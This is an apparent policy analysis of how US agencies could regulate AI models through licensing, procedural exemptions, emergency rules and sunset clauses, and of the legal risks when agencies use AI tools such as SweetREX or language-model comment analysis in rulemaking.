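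In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a licensing system in which developers would need government approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it. They also consider letting the government classify dangerous AI research. They want Congress to exempt both measures from notice and comment, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. They accept that Congress must first create the power, because no agency has it now.

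By one calculation, approval of a new reporting form can take up to 208 days. That total leaves out the last step the source lists, a 60-day review by the budget office, which would make it 268. But an agency can do some of this work while it takes comments on the rule itself, so an exemption from form approval would save more time on later changes to the form than on the original rule.

They also suggest that Congress could implicitly exempt an agency from White House review by setting a deadline too short to allow it. But under the executive order on that review, an agency in a hurry is still supposed to notify the reviewers promptly and leave them enough time. A short deadline is even less likely to excuse an agency from taking comments.

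Mark and Scher would still let courts review whether the licensing standards are arbitrary, which the export-control exemption prevents. Constitutional limits would also remain. If courts treat releasing a model as speech, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A developer could usually demand a hearing before losing a license, except when the danger is imminent. Classifying research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

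The exemption's main weakness is that the agency might first learn from a lawsuit about a flaw that commenters would have pointed out, such as a safety test that developers can easily cheat on. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to invite comments soon after each rule takes effect and making the rule lapse unless the agency answers them.

Congress could let an agency issue temporary emergency rules for AI models, as the Labor Department has been able to do for workplace safety since 1970. If workers face grave danger, the department can issue a standard that takes effect at once and also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which it is supposed to finish within six months. Courts have blocked most of the emergency standards that employers challenged, including the COVID-19 vaccination and testing rule for large employers in 2022. A similar power over AI models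 would replace the uncertain good cause exception with a test written by Congress, but the agency would still need strong evidence of the danger.

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed these deadlines, and environmental groups have had to ask courts to set new ones. A stricter law could make an AI rule expire unless the agency renewed it. That would remove outdated rules but also let opponents end a good rule by delaying its renewal.

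A court can set a deadline for an agency's decision but can't write the rule, so the delay can continue even after a victory like Sweden's over the European Commission. In the United States, people who want an AI rule may also lack standing to sue. An agency that hurries to meet a court's deadline may produce a thin explanation that another court rejects.

For a computing threshold, the most promising combination is an explicit power to update it, a short comment period for updates, and ordinary court review afterward. An emergency power with an expiry date would suit sudden dangers better than a permanent exemption.

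### AI tools within existing law

Agencies could also use AI to do the same work faster. The health department took about 200 days after comments closed to produce the final text of its rule for predictive tools. If reading comments and drafting answers took half of those days and AI had cut that time by 80%, the department would have saved 80 days, and the rule would have taken 186 days from proposal to publication instead of 266. White House review and the required waiting periods would have stayed the same.

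Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, according to Caputo. The best-known use in rulemaking is SweetREX, which Goodwin and Salem describe in *FAR from the APA*, a June 2026 post on Notice & Comment. An economics undergraduate created the tool, which runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The Department of Government Efficiency used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations, and reportedly to write all of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's deregulatory rules. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why in writing. Neither agency appears to have published a measurement of the time saved.

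Agencies have also tried using language models to analyze public comments. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed rules, cites a 2024 project in which the federal Head Start office did this for a proposal about its preschool program. Such tools are well suited to sorting comments, but missing one significant point can put a rule at risk. One unanswered objection was enough to stop the EPA's ozone plan. If 20,000 comments raise 200 significant points and a tool finds 99% of them, it still misses two.

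Tran and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, to find every sentence that cited a source in real comments about AI policy. It found about 90% of the sentences that human readers had marked, which gives a rough measure of accuracy. Current models would probably do better, but finding a citation is easier than recognizing that an objection could defeat a rule, so an agency would still need people to check the results.

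AI also makes comments easier to write. Fake comments are an old problem. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 net neutrality proceeding were fake. Agencies can mostly disregard such campaigns because they are legally required to answer only significant points, regardless of how many people make them. Thousands of different technical objections, each with its own plausible figures, would be much harder to disregard. In May 2024, the House passed a bill on handling mass and computer-generated comments, but it did not become law. No study appears to have measured how machine-written comments have affected the length or content of federal rules.

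The legal danger is that a court finds that an agency gave a well-written explanation without making a real decision. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reported growing concern in July that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to defend. Goodwin and Salem argue that if a model gives weight to a factor Congress excluded, the agency has unknowingly relied on that factor too. They want agencies to learn how a model was trained, but agencies usually buy AI through a fast procedure for commercial products, which gives them little power to demand more than other customers get. They recommend slower, negotiated purchases for models used in rulemaking.

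They probably ask too much of agencies. Judges can't see inside an official's head either, and they normally review the reasons and evidence the agency puts on the record. Another post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog takes this view, arguing that a rule that ignores key evidence will fail whether or not AI helped write it. A rule whose explanation cites an invented study would be an obvious example. A judge who knew what text a model was trained on would also learn little from it about why the agency chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

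Requiring staff to justify disagreement in writing is a more serious problem. Busy staff may accept a recommendation because rejecting it takes longer, and the agency might then be unable to show that any official considered the alternatives. No court appears to have decided a challenge to a federal rule on that ground. An agency could protect itself by making staff explain why they accept or reject each recommendation, and by keeping the instructions, the model's answers and the corrections.

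Caputo would legally require agencies to keep such records, including each AI system's purpose, tests and versions. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems properly. If updating a system effectively amended the rule it applied, the agency would need a new round of procedure. For example, if the Commerce Department used an AI system to decide which models were dangerous enough to report, replacing that system could change which developers had to file reports. Caputo expects the total burden to fall because one audit can support many decisions, but for a single rule the records would be extra work.
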